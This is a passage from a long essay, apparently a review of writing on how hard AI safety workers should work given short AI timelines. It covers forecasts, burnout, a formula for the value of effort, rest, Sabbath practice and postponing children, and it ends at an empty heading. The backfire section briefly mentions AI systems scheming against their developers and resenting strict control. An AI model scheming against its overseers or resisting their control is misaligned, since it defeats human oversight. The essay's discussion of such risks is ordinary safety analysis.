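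His practical argument doesn't depend on this theory. He argued that frightening people makes sense if they are trapped in a burning house, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades and nobody has a quick way out, frightening them leaves them exhausted and scared but no less trapped. He thought people were especially likely to burn out when a problem felt urgent and nothing they did seemed to help. He had also seen frightened people, himself included, lose sight of ordinary morality.

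### How readers answered him

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that 2028 was too early. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive between about 2032 and 2037. So under about 80% of the forecasts people had put on record, a normal-looking start to 2028 would be no reason to change course. Valentine replied that he hadn't known this, because almost everyone he heard from was worried about the next few years. He later conceded that picking one date for everyone was much harder than he had thought.

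The invented forecast shows another difficulty. At the start of 2027, its median is the end of 2031, five years away. If 2027 passes without transformative AI, the forecaster has to remove that year and scale up the remaining probabilities. The median then moves to about the spring of 2033, slightly more than five years away. This sounds just like a Shepard tone, although the forecaster is calm and has made no mistake.

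Habryka also thought that things would mostly get "continuously more crunch-like" as AI progress accelerated. If pressure rises steadily, people saving effort for crunch time have no event that clearly marks its start, and people who plan to reassess later may never reach a date that feels calm enough to do it fairly.

Other readers proposed different schedules. One thought sprinting now and relaxing in 2028 was exactly backwards, and that most people should relax more now and sprint harder as the end approached, with a few always sprinting in case it came early. Another thought early work had more leverage, because the world was just waking up to AI and powerful interests would later dominate the debate. But that reader had tried working harder now, accepting that they would burn out later, and had burned out immediately. A third suggested that people who expected the world to end in 2027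 should commit to relaxing in 2028, while those who expected it in 2030 or later should take a break in 2026 and then carry on. A commenter who worked 50 to 70 hours a week doubted that timelines should affect pace at all, and expected to work about as hard if timelines lengthened by 15 years.

Many readers disliked the psychological theory. One called it Bulverism, which means assuming that people are wrong and then explaining why they made the mistake. Another pointed out that people can be terrified of a real danger, so their terror doesn't show that the danger isn't there. A third compared the post to telling people to relax about covid. If a forecast gives a 50% chance that trouble will come after a certain date, it makes little sense to stop worrying just because that date has passed.

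Valentine had asked whether *AI 2027* gave sincere forecasts or dates picked to be close enough to scare people. Kokotajlo answered that he "honestly thought the timeline was that short". By then he put the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 at 50%, and his timelines had lengthened by about a year. He said this had been really nice psychologically, because they had not been lengthening from 2020 to 2024. Someone who enjoys longer timelines has a motive to believe in them, which is the opposite of the bias Valentine suspected. But Valentine's theory concerns motives people can't see in themselves, so one forecaster's account of his feelings can't refute it.

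Some readers thought the theory could be tested before 2028. One proposed looking at which topics get attention, since too much attention to forecasts of AI's arrival would support Valentine's theory. This reader thought that such forecasts are emotionally gripping but less important to strategy than their popularity suggests, and that technical work on how models function is less gripping but more important than its popularity suggests. The same reader guessed that the theory was right about a majority of people in AI safety and wrong about the rest. Another suggested using a standard mood questionnaire to see whether people feel worse after becoming convinced of the danger. Valentine loved the idea but said he was poorly suited to carrying it out.

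### What 2026 did to the test

Valentine gave two versions of the condition for his reassessment, and the events of 2026 affect them differently. The main version was that the situation would feel basically as it did in mid-2025. That now looks unlikely, because by the end of 2026 forecasts had shortened so much and many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly become so alarmed.

He also wrote that people should reconsider if they saw more evidence of "increasing direness" than of actual doom. This could easily be true in January 2028, but it would be little help in judging whether the danger was real. The world would look equally dire whether the danger was growing but hadn't yet led to catastrophe or frightened people were imagining it.

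The evidence so far also gives little support to the idea that fear exaggerated forecasts of AI progress. In Todd's comparison over 18 months, AI experts underestimated progress. In March 2026, Cotra said she had underestimated AI again, according to The Cognitive Revolution. If fear had inflated their forecasts, they should have overestimated progress. These results concern only how quickly AI improves, not whether people exaggerate the chance that it will kill everyone, which nobody can check against past cases.

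A more useful date would be one by which the evidence should look different depending on who is right. In the comments on Valentine's post, Vladimir Nesov noted that companies cannot keep increasing their spending on training at the same pace. He expected that growth to run out between 2027 and 2029, and the effect on models to show about a year later. If AI had still not passed a critical threshold by then, the slowdown would be a specific reason to expect longer timelines. Another reader expected growth in computing power to slow by around 2030 and thought 2032 or 2034 might be a reasonable time to reassess. These dates are useful for personal planning because a quiet year before them wouldn't be surprising.

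### If the warnings look like false alarms

A slowdown would give safety researchers more time, but it could also make people less willing to listen to them. In 2025 an EA Forum writer asked whether the field was ready for an AI winter, a period when progress slows and investors lose interest. The writer cited an estimate by Epoch AI that by 2030 companies could carry out training runs about 10,000 times as large as that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Beyond that, they would face severe shortages of power, chips and money. Kokotajlo had made a similar argument in a debate. Spending on the largest training run had grown roughly 300-fold in five years, and the same growth again would mean a $500 billion run in 2030, which he thought no company could afford.

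Many people who donate to AI safety hold much of their wealth in AI companies, so a crash could cut the field's funding just as critics were calling it alarmist. Benjamin Todd warned that this could make new policies harder to pass for some years. The forum writer added that people who wanted to dismiss the whole field could use every failed prediction against it. Meanwhile, the companies would probably keep trying to build human-level AI, and might reach it in 2040 instead of 2030.

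Yet the writer advised people to act as if timelines were very short, especially for the next five years or so, and to consider living as if they had only ten years left. This advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. People who followed it could enter an AI winter with little money and no plans for a longer life, when the field would need them to keep working with less funding and public support.

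Another forum writer saw a crash as an opportunity to push for restrictions, because investors would desert the AI companies, journalists would turn on them, and the public would be angry about the wasted money. The writer wanted donors to fund a movement outside AI safety to do this. The idea might suit experienced campaigners, but it would not restore the reputation of researchers whose forecasts seemed to have failed.

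Habryka thought it made sense for short timelines to get more publicity, since those scenarios require action now. But he expected many people to conclude that the field had confidently predicted early arrival, and he thought this would cause conflict in most outcomes. Valentine worried that most people can't make sense of a 10% chance of disaster, and hear either that it won't happen or that it certainly will.

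Even an accurate forecaster faces this problem. In the invented forecast, transformative AI has a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, so there is a 65% chance that 2030 begins without it. If that happens, listeners who remember only "by 2029" will probably think the forecaster was wrong. It would help to include the chance of a later arrival every time the forecast is given, and to say beforehand what a slowdown would look like. This might also be easier on the forecaster, who could then treat 2029 ending without transformative AI as an ordinary result instead of an embarrassment.

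## Elias Schmied's argument for trying less hard

Salamon, Ord and Valentine mostly treat an hour of AI safety work as useful or, at worst, wasted. Elias Schmied worries that the hour could do harm. In *A simple argument for trying less hard*, which he posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong in June 2026, he treats this possibility as a reason to ease off. By trying hard he means working very hard, pushing oneself to the brink and being intensely goal-directed. His argument has four steps:

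1. People are very unsure whether their work helps or harms.
2. They should therefore take great care over their judgment, so that they don't do more harm than good on average.
3. Trying hard distorts judgment. It tempts people to reason towards whatever justifies their work, and it leaves them less slack to question it.
4. Other things being equal, they should therefore try less hard.

Schmied's argument would apply even to someone who could work 80 hours a week for decades without tiring, so it differs from the usual warning that overwork leads to burnout. Such a person might be more worrying, since they could keep going in the wrong direction for longer. He names Salamon's essay on emergencies as the closest forerunner, but thinks her doubts come from her belief that making AI safe is very hard. His own doubts are about whether anyone can foresee how their actions will affect the far future.

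The argument therefore applies most strongly to people trying to improve the long-term future. A charity that hands out malaria nets can find out within a few years whether fewer children are dying, but nobody can find out whether an AI law passed in 2026 will make the next thousand years go better. Schmied notes that people focused on the long term nevertheless tend to be more intense. He grants that they may have reasons for this, since they think more is at stake and often expect AI soon.

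One EA Forum reader asked why long-term effects should count for AI safety but not for global health, since saving lives today also changes the distant future. The reader added that even the short-term effects of health work could be bad overall because of how it affects tiny animals in the soil. Schmied answered that people who don't aim at the long term face less uncertainty about how to do good. So the uncertainty depends as much on which effects a person counts as on the field they work in. A donor can be fairly confident about malaria nets when judging them by deaths prevented this decade, but not when judging them by their effect on the year 3000.

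### How safety work could backfire

Schmied lists many ways safety work could do harm. He is sceptical of several but thinks people can't ignore them. One concerns how many organisations build advanced AI. If only a few companies do, governments can regulate them more easily, but a small group may end up with enormous power. If many organisations do, more people can misuse AI. A policy that reduces one danger can therefore increase the other, and experts disagree widely about which is greater.

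Efforts to control AI systems could also go wrong. If future systems behave roughly like people, strict control might make them resent the people in charge. And if AI systems can suffer, some safety techniques might cause suffering on a large scale.

Another worry is that successful safety work can make things worse by giving false reassurance. The forum writer Wei Dai, whom Anthony DiGiovanni cites in his collection *Quotes*, distinguishes problems that company leaders and officials can understand from problems they are likely to miss. Leaders will probably hold back an AI system while they can see that something is wrong with it. If researchers fix the visible problems first, companies may release the system sooner, leaving less time to find the rest.

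Finally, safety work can speed up AI. Safety researchers helped develop a training method in which humans rate a model's answers. This method made chatbots more useful, and some people think it sped up AI. Schmied also says AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Schmied supports his first step with a remark by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Wiblin asked whether people could be reasonably confident that their projects helped, with odds of perhaps 60 to 40, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky replied, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." He meant that the odds are even closer to 50–50, and he expected them to move closer still as people discover more considerations.

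Schmied's example was research on detecting whether an AI is scheming against its developers. It might work, but it might also draw people away from a better approach, make them think the problem is solved, or help someone use an obedient AI to seize power. Even a good researcher might do harm by annoying the wrong person at the wrong time.

Karnofsky was talking about effects over billions of years. Wiblin thought 60 to 40 was fair for some technical and security work when judged by its effects over the next 20 to 50 years, though he thought most projects would probably make no difference. Karnofsky broadly agreed that 60 to 40 becomes more reasonable as the scope shrinks. But he said most people who go into AI want a larger effect, and that those who want to be sure of doing good should consider farm animal welfare or global poverty. He was still excited to work on AI safety himself.

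Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, put the chance that AI safety has done more good than harm so far at "maybe 60%", with very little confidence in the number. Readers of the list suggested other harms. One feared that safety arguments might drive somebody to violence. Geoffrey Miller was most worried that companies such as Anthropic recruit naive young effective altruists for safety work that amounts to little more than public relations. Jamie Harris pointed out that if AI turns out to be safe and very useful, slowing it down would delay the benefits.

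Schmied left the danger of crying wolf off his list because he thinks many safety workers aren't confident enough of doom to lose credibility if it doesn't come. Habryka would probably have included it, since he expected the public to remember a confident prediction of early arrival.

### When more effort does less good

Uncertainty alone is no reason to work less. If a project has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, doing twice as much of it still does twice as much good on average. If the chance of helping is below 50%, it makes more sense to stop or do something else. So Schmied's conclusion depends on the third step, and on how far extra effort lowers the chance of helping.

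Schmied doesn't put numbers on this, so the figures here are invented. Let p be the chance that the work helps, and suppose that it otherwise does an equal amount of harm. Then:

Value = effort × (2p − 1)

The part in brackets is the chance of helping minus the chance of harming. A person who puts in one unit of effort with p at 0.55 produces a value of 0.10. If they work 50% more but their judgment suffers enough to lower p to 0.53, the value falls to 1.5 × 0.06, or 0.09.

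The result reverses when p starts higher. The third column of this table again assumes that 50% more effort lowers p by two percentage points. The last column shows how far p would have to fall to cancel out the extra effort.

| Starting p | Value at normal effort | Value at 1.5 times the effort | Fall in p that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.3 points |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.7 points |
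| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 3.3 points |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 8.3 points |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.29 | 15 points |

At Karnofsky's odds, even an unnoticeable loss of judgment is enough to make working harder a mistake. At 60%, the figure Schmied gave for the field so far, the same person should work harder unless doing so lowers p by more than about three percentage points. Someone distributing malaria nets, with p at perhaps 0.95, has little reason to worry about losing some judgment by working harder.

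The assumption that harm and help are equally large matters a lot. If the harm were twice as large as the help, the work would be worth doing only when p is above two thirds, and someone whose p is 60% should stop altogether. Wiblin's point that most work makes no difference matters less, because it shrinks the values in both columns by the same proportion.

The formula also gives a reason to spend time checking the direction of the work. Suppose the person at 0.55 gives up one working day in five to read critics and reconsider the project. This is worthwhile if it raises p by more than 1.25 percentage points. For the person at 0.95, no amount of reflection could make up for the lost day, because p can't rise above 1.

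Salamon had discussed whether such checking requires a slower pace in *The correct response to uncertainty is not half-speed*, in January 2016. She was driving down a long road to a hotel when she began to worry that she had passed it, and she slowed from 60 miles per hour to 30 while she wondered whether to turn back. But 60 would have got her there sooner whichever direction the hotel was in. For a piece of writing that the writer has doubts about, she advised considering the choice for a minute and then, for example, writing at full force for a fixed time before stopping to evaluate it.

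Several readers defended the slow driver, who could look for landmarks and would have less distance to drive back if she was wrong. Their argument is close to Schmied's. Salamon's scheduled stops would fix much of the damage if hard work does harm by crowding out time to think, but if the harm comes from making people want a particular answer, they may already be convinced of it by the time they stop.

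### Whether effort distorts judgment

Schmied gives little evidence for the third step. His main statement of it is that the harder people push towards a goal, the more they bend the evidence to justify it and the less room they have to question what they are doing. In a footnote, he calls this "well-known in psychology" but cites no study, and he says that Opus 4.8, an AI model, wrote the sentence.

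He then turns to active inference, a theory of the brain in which beliefs and desires are both expectations about the world. The theory matches his experience, since not getting what he wants feels much like being caught off guard by something he hadn't been paying attention to. He suspects that wanting something changes how people perceive the world at a level that conscious effort can't fully correct. He calls this part more speculative and supports it mostly with introspection.

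The few readers who commented on *A simple argument for trying less hard* on LessWrong discussed this passage more than the advice. One found beliefs and desires easy to tell apart, because beliefs are about what is already true and desires are about what isn't, and added that believing something will happen doesn't make it happen. Another cited the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and concluded that the two are related but not hard to distinguish. A third agreed with Schmied and thought the people with the most distorted judgment would be the quickest to explain his argument away.

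Even if desire distorts belief, desire and effort are different. A founder who works 30 hours a week may be desperate for the company's plan to be right, while a contractor who works 60 may not care. Schmied's definition of trying hard covers both long hours and intense attachment to a goal, but his remarks about desire apply mainly to the attachment. Someone could perhaps reduce that attachment without working less, by having savings or keeping friends outside the organisation.

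There is better evidence on how arguing for a position affects people's beliefs. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where organisers assign sides at random, so debaters can't choose the side they already believe. The debaters came to believe facts that favoured their side and grew more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but it persisted after an hour of hearing both sides, and even when the rewards for accuracy were ten times as large.

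A safety worker who spends the week defending an organisation's plan to funders might come to believe in the plan for the same reason. But the experiment tested the effect of taking a side, so it doesn't show whether arguing for 60 hours a week distorts beliefs more than arguing for 30. It does give people a reason to let someone else evaluate their project, however many hours they work.

Research on mindsets comes closer to supporting Schmied's argument. According to the summary in *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*, people who are still weighing a choice are open to all kinds of information, but once they begin carrying it out, they focus on the goal and pay less attention to anything new. But someone who works 30 hours a week on a chosen project is also carrying out a decision. The narrower mindset has advantages too, since people in it learned better from rewards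 in one experiment.

The claim about slack is easier to accept. Someone who works 40 hours a week has 20 more hours to read a critic or talk to an outsider than someone who works 60. But they may not use the extra hours that way, as Ben Pace's remark about watching YouTube suggests.

Hard work can also improve judgment. A researcher who runs twice as many experiments may find out sooner that a method fails. But more experiments help much less with the uncertainty that concerns Schmied, because an experiment can show that a method for controlling AI works without showing whether the method will make the future better.

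Organisations could test the third step fairly easily by asking staff to assess criticisms of their own project during a rush and again after a quiet month. Outsiders could assess the same criticisms for comparison. If Schmied is right, staff should be more dismissive during the rush, and the difference should be largest among those who had worked the longest hours.

### Replies to the argument

The first EA Forum commenter had never thought of the argument and found it "obviously correct in retrospect", but doubted that "trying less hard" was the right name for the advice, because checking one's judgment and plans is also a way of trying hard. The commenter suggested that people should rush less hard in a direction they have already fixed. Schmied replied that consciously trying to be more objective might not have the same effect as trying less hard. He was also unhappy with how he had framed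 the essay, and thought he could have been clearer about how the distortion happens.

Another reader proposed a milder conclusion, that people who want to try very hard should remember to think well and correct their course. Someone replied that this doesn't quite work if trying hard is what damages their thinking. The LessWrong reader who agreed with Schmied similarly said that people who strain to be objective bring the same distortions to the effort and end up insisting that everyone else is irrational. Both replies depend on how strong the third step is. If the distortion is mild, a person might correct most of it with a fixed review date and a colleague who is free to say no.

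Another objection was that individual judgment may not matter much if the group acts rationally. The reader who raised it compared the field to a court, where the prosecution and the defence each argue for a conclusion assigned in advance and the better argument is supposed to win. Partisan researchers might likewise reach good conclusions together, though the reader wasn't sure how well the analogy fitted.

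Schmied doubted that a group could be well calibrated if none of its members were. A business that misjudges its customers can fail, which removes its mistaken ideas from the market, but nobody gets that kind of feedback about the long-term future. He accepted that good arguments gain influence to some extent, citing the growing concern about AI risk over the previous ten years. But he thought a bias towards action also affects which ideas succeed, and that most of the risks on his list get too little discussion.

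The debaters in the experiment were still biased after an hour of argument. A court doesn't need its lawyers to change their minds, because a judge or jury with no stake in the case makes the decision. In AI safety, funders would probably have to do the judging, but many of them come from the same movement as the people they fund, so they are poorly suited to it. The field would also need people whose job is to argue that a project does harm, and few organisations pay anyone to do that.

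The same reader argued that no option, including doing less, is neutral if people are as responsible for the harm they fail to prevent as for the harm they cause. Schmied agreed that people shouldn't do nothing. He said the distortion lowers the expected value of acting, and people have to weigh this against everything else. The reader thought the objection also applied to trying less hard, but Schmied wasn't sure what that meant. Under the formula, a person with p at 0.60 who halves their effort gives up half the good they could expect to do, unless working less improves their judgment enough to make up for it.

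Schmied made no claim about how much his argument should change anyone's behaviour. He didn't know how hard people in the field were trying, and said the reasons for trying even harder might outweigh his. He was often in awe of people who work extremely hard and said he couldn't do it himself.

The essay drew only a handful of comments on each forum. On 19 June, Schmied posted the list of possible harms separately because he thought it deserved its own page, and it reached a score of 52. In the comments on that post, he and DiGiovanni debated at length whether people can infer anything from the effects they know about, which may be a tiny and biased sample of all effects. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can weigh the harms and benefits precisely enough to call a project good or bad without making an arbitrary choice. If he is right, people can't say whether p is 0.49 or 0.60, so they can't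 use the formula to decide how hard to work.

In the comments on *A simple argument for trying less hard*, Schmied also suggested how some people could keep working at full intensity. They would admit that they were working too hard to think clearly about what they were doing, and warn others to be careful about listening to them. He would respect them more for this and thought it could even be heroic. This would divide the field into people who work at full intensity and people who keep enough distance to tell them when to stop. But Schmied guessed that the most influential people are also among the hardest workers, so the people everyone else follows may be the ones who most need to give the warning.

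## Protecting rest, family and interests outside the work

Writers give two reasons for people in AI safety to protect the hours they free up if they take Schmied's advice and ease off. Some argue that rested people do better work. Others think an evening with friends or a child is worth having even if it does nothing for the work. Both reasons usually support taking the same day off, but someone who can work every Sunday for a year without slowing down has only the second reason to stop.

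### Rest as part of the work

Spencer Greenberg, whose team ran the 2026 survey of strain, told 80,000 Hours that rest matters mostly because it helps people perform well. He asked listeners to imagine someone training for the Olympics who cares only about winning. Even that person doesn't push their body to the limit every day, because they would get injured. They take real rest, and on some days they practise something else. Greenberg thought people who grind all the time have a naive idea of maximum performance.

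The comparison with athletes shows that even a completely dedicated person can have good reason to rest, but not how much rest they need. Unlike AI safety researchers, athletes can time themselves to find out quickly whether a training plan is working, and they know the date of the Games.

Greenberg describes vigilance as a state that prepares the body for drastic action against a nearby danger. It is unhealthy when permanent, and he says it can even upset digestion. People who follow every piece of AI news keep triggering it. Facing a fear usually weakens it, and some of them believe that facing the news will toughen them. But Greenberg has a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified. The friend constantly checks the weather before each trip and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he only learns that flying is safe when he has checked a lot and the sky is perfect.

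Rodriguez, who was interviewing Greenberg, pointed out that unlike flying, existential risks really are dangerous. But she and Greenberg agreed that tracking every update doesn't make anyone safer either. Greenberg guessed that people who check a news story learn of no new danger at least 97% of the time. If so, someone who checks 20 times a day learns of a new danger at most about four times a week. Checking once each morning would turn up the same news no more than a day late, which is soon enough for most jobs.

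Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. He accepted that people who work on AI need more than that, and suggested they choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. Once they trust those sources to cover what matters, they can stop constantly checking for news.

For time off, he recommended "glad you did it" activities. People often open social media because they need a rest, and end up reading something alarming. Walking the dog or calling a friend would meet the same need without the regret. A common mistake is to replace the scrolling with something productive, which leaves the person just as tired. He also passed on survey respondents' advice to have friends outside the field and to act on the first signs of trouble, such as poor sleep or slightly lower motivation.

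Guilt is harder to give up, because many people believe it makes them work. Greenberg borrowed a thought experiment from the psychologist David Burns, who asks people to imagine a dial that controls the strength of an emotion. Rodriguez said she would turn her fear far down, though not to zero. Greenberg didn't think anyone could simply swap guilt for enthusiasm. He suggested trying other motives, such as curiosity or working with a friend, on small tasks where failure matters little.

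Most of this is general self-help, and the interview came out on the same day as Greenberg's self-help book, *The 12 Levers*. As Rodriguez said at the start, neither she nor Greenberg is an expert on mental health among people who work on existential risk. He cited no trial of this advice among AI safety workers. But cutting down on news is easy to try and to reverse, so anyone can do it for two weeks and see whether it helps.

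### Greenberg's equation

Greenberg and his co-author also have an equation for how much a person produces:

Value = time × efficiency × importance

Time is hours worked, efficiency is how much the person gets done per hour, and importance is how much the result matters by their own values. The figures are invented because Greenberg gave none.

| Week | Hours | Efficiency | Importance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
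| Ordinary week | 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40 |
| Longer hours, nothing else changes | 60 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 60 |
| Longer hours, tired | 60 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Longer hours, tired, slightly worse project | 60 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 38 |
| Four hours given up to find a better project | 36 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 54 |

Someone who works 60 hours a week instead of 40 still accomplishes more if the only effect is a 20% fall in efficiency. If tiredness also makes them drift onto a project that matters 20% less, they accomplish less of value than they did in 40 hours. If average efficiency falls to two thirds, the extra 20 hours add nothing.

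Greenberg thinks that adding hours is often the worst way for productive people to get more done, unless they are working too little to begin with, though he admitted that he tends to do it himself. The equation doesn't prove him right, because it doesn't show how fast efficiency falls as hours rise, which varies between people. It does show that time is limited. A week has 168 hours, so someone who already works 60 can't even triple them, whereas one project may easily matter ten times as much as another. And because importance depends on the person's own values, the equation can't show that an hour of safety work is worth more than an hour with a daughter.

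### Slack and the Sabbath

People have to notice a more important project before they can move to it. Salamon told Shlegeris that she expected people working 35 hours a week to notice more than people working 60, and she referred him to two essays, one on slack and one on the Sabbath.

In *Slack gives you space to notice/reflect on subtle things*, Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, sorts what people do into deliberate work, rest, and noticing things that have no immediate use. When too much is going on, the noticing stops first. People who skip rest are eventually forced by their bodies to spend a week recovering, but they get no such warning when they stop noticing things, and never have the thoughts they would have had.

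Raemon used to value slack mainly as a reserve for surprises. He changed his mind after his team took on many difficult projects one winter and he discussed it with John Wentworth, who explained that slack gives people room to notice things. Raemon thought noticing mattered most for problems that nobody knows how to solve, such as AI alignment. In an earlier essay, *My slack budget*, he wrote that building up spare capacity, for example through restorative friendships or a better home, isn't selfish and belongs in a person's long-term budget for improving the world.

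The claim about noticing is hard to test because people can't count the ideas they didn't have. One reader of *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, an agnostic who practises Orthodox Judaism, offered an example. The reader often found the Sabbath the most productive day of the week, despite being offline and unable to write anything down. On the most recent Sabbath, a random paperback had led the reader to a neglected problem that might be important.

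In *Sabbath hard and go home*, Ben Hoffman describes how he came to see the value of a Sabbath by accident. He grew up in a liberal Jewish family and thought the traditional bans on writing, driving and lighting fires were silly. Then he went camping alone for two nights, forgot his spare battery and kept his phone mostly off. He was soon able to think about parts of his life that had overwhelmed him the day before, and wished he had done this years earlier. A weekly Sabbath would have given him the chance to do so within seven days of noticing a problem.

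Hoffman defines leisure as time when a person isn't responding to a steady stream of demands, whether from a boss or a newsfeed. He also values the Sabbath's strict rules as a warning that something is wrong, since people who can't prepare food a day ahead, walk to their friends or go without a day's pay will find them almost impossible to keep. Jewish law lets people break the Sabbath to save lives, but he says that those who break it every week should consider that they may be in a permanent state of emergency.

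Counting how often people claim an exception to their day off is a good response to those who say AI is too urgent for days off, because someone who claims it 52 times a year can see that it has become routine. But the count doesn't identify the cause. A fellow whose grant ends in March might keep working for lack of money, and an evaluator might do so because of an anxious manager. Someone who sincerely believes that lives are at stake every week will also keep claiming the exception.

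Jason Green-Lowe replied to Hoffman that an Orthodox Sabbath may leave only two hours free from prayers, meals and songs, and that helpful people often spend those hours clearing up. He thought relaxing was surprisingly hard with or without rules, since a person can also spend a weekend worrying about a dinner party.

*Rest Days vs Recovery Days* distinguishes two kinds of days off, which may explain why some people come back from a weekend still tired. On a recovery day, people are too worn out to do much besides lie in bed, watch television or play with their phones. They may need such days, but the writer, who had burned out at CFAR, says these days don't refresh them. On a rest day, they have some energy, no obligations, and freedom to do whatever they feel like at that moment. The writer would like everyone to have at least one rest day a month. A rest day needs some rules, because otherwise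 work gradually creeps back in, but too many may keep people from ever learning what they find restful.

Free time may not be enough, though. Salamon said many people had told her that they set aside days for friends but still couldn't enjoy doing nothing together, for instance at the beach with some beers. She had lost some of this ability herself, after years of choosing activities that fitted a story about why her actions mattered. She found this habit hard to break on purpose, because resting in order to work better is another example of it. If she is right, people who rest only to help their work may not get that benefit.

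### Living slowly when time may be short

Greenberg also gave the second reason when he told 80,000 Hours that people who think everything must serve the greatest good feel pressure to invent useful reasons for whatever else they care about. He thought it more honest to say that he has friends because he values human connection and they bring him joy. Rodriguez had wanted to work 80-hour weeks, which part of her considered the most moral choice, but she also wanted a child. She chose motherhood knowing that the two conflicted, and said she had to grieve for the life she gave up.

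Greenberg advises people to work out what they value for its own sake and find a balance that feels right, partly because he doesn't believe in objective moral truths. He acknowledged that many philosophers do. Someone who believes they have a duty to do as much good as possible won't be satisfied by learning what they happen to want. He could tell them only that neglecting their other values gets harder over time and can lead to burnout, which repeats the first reason.

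In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, relies much less on usefulness. She says she has lived in two worlds since learning about AI. In the Fast World, people expect everything to change within a few years. In the Slow World, there is always next year, and it's fine to let a day slip by. She thinks people trying to reduce the risk should work in the Fast World but not live in it.

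She calls life in the Slow World "ultimately a form of denial", because she takes the forecasts seriously but spends most of her time feeling as if they were false. She can stand the Fast World for only a few hours before her mind snaps back to the Slow World.

She recommends the denial anyway, mostly because the alternative affects her feelings for other people. To be happy for a friend who gets engaged, she has to imagine decades of marriage, and to grieve for someone, she has to imagine many years without them. If she expected the world to end in two years, both events would mean less to her. She also worries about coming to pity commuters and schoolchildren, as if they were swimming against a tsunami they couldn't see, which would be arrogant, and worse if the forecasts were wrong. People who feel short of time may also make rash decisions about money, sex or drink. And she likes the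 Slow World, with its coffee in bed on Sundays and regular evenings at the pub with her housemates.

She may need less denial than she thinks. The invented forecast used earlier gives an even chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by the end of 2031, and its arrival needn't end anyone's marriage. Couples know that one of them could die young, and they still look forward to growing old together. Hope becomes denial only when people ignore the danger in decisions it should affect. That risk is greater for someone whose job is to judge how close the danger is, because they would have to keep the comforting belief from influencing their work.

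Sarah finds support in C. S. Lewis's *On Living in an Atomic Age* (1948). Lewis reminded readers frightened by the atomic bomb that they were certain to die even before it was invented. If the bomb came, he wanted them to be "doing sensible and human things", such as working, bathing the children or chatting over a pint, rather than huddling in fear. Sarah likewise sees dignity in being busy with ordinary life when disaster strikes. She chooses to read Lewis as endorsing the Slow World, but admits that she is projecting her own "slightly flimsy thesis" onto him.

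Lewis still wanted people to keep death in view, and thought the bomb had usefully woken them from a dream. He expected readers to object that the bomb threatened civilisation as well as individual lives. He answered that all life will end anyway when the universe runs down, so what matters is whether anything exists beyond nature, and he spent the rest of the essay arguing that something does. A commenter on an online copy objected that it makes a considerable difference if humanity dies out thousands or millions of times sooner. Even Lewis granted that passengers on a sinking ship would care to hear that the boiler might blow up now. Readers who don't share his faith can still accept his advice not to let fear take over their lives, but that advice doesn't tell people trying to prevent a catastrophe how long to work.

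Sarah's friend Rafael Ruiz, in *Live like you only have 10 years left*, replied that the Slow World is avoidance and that people should live fast as well as work fast. Setting burnout aside, he treated time as interchangeable, so an hour at the pub is an hour lost to steering the future. He doesn't care much about pubs or weddings, and he accepted that few people are like him. One commenter disagreed, saying that good everyday experiences matter even more if there isn't much life left. Another, who had experienced mania or hypomania, warned that constant urgency, long hours and a sense of special importance closely resemble it. Someone in that state finds it very hard to tell grandiose delusions from reasoned conclusions.

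Ruiz sets aside burnout, the first reason for protecting private life, and the second reason has little force for someone who is bored by weddings. His conclusion may be right for him, but it doesn't follow for Sarah, who would give up much more.

### Salamon's decision to postpone a child

Sarah can keep her Sunday coffee with almost no effect on her work. A child takes far more time, and people can't put off the decision to have one indefinitely. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon said she was "actively not excited" about people setting aside their romantic and reproductive goals because of AI. She feared that giving up such deep goals damages people's ability to care about anything, though she called this probably the hardest of her opinions to justify.

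She explained part of the reason in the comments. Around 2016, she really wanted to try to have a child but decided she probably shouldn't, because AI might come soon and she could help make it safe. She used every technique she knew to consult the intuitive part of her mind, which she calls the "animal", and it seemed to prefer waiting until after AI had transformed the world. She also asked people around her who might understand the psychology, and most thought she seemed fine, both then and a few years later.

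But after a while she fell into what she described as "a sort of bleached out depression" and struggled to care about anything. She thought the decision was partly the cause, though she found the connection very hard to see directly. It became harder to mean what she did and easier to go through the motions of trying.

Her explanation was that people can sincerely state a belief without it affecting what they feel or want. Someone may say they will have children "after the Singularity", the point at which AI changes everything, but intuitively take this to mean never. They may also be repeating what everyone around them says.

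This is one person's account of her own mind, given about six years after the decision, and other things could have caused the depression. But she had examined her feelings carefully and asked others for their opinion, and neither revealed a problem. This casts doubt on a common safeguard, so feeling fine about making the same choice today shouldn't be too reassuring.

Waiting is also a bet on when AI will arrive. Under the invented forecast, a woman who is 35 at the start of 2027 and puts off having a child until transformative AI arrives has a 50% chance of still waiting at 40 and a 30% chance of still waiting at 45. Her plan works only if AI goes well and either arrives in time or can extend her fertility.

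A reader called Sherrinford noticed that the discussion treated children only as a way for parents to fulfil their own goals, and wondered whether people who expect AI within about eight years, and think it unlikely to go well, should let that affect whether they have children. Nobody replied. Salamon's warning is about how postponement affects the parent, so it doesn't settle what is fair to the child.

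### Bensinger's objection

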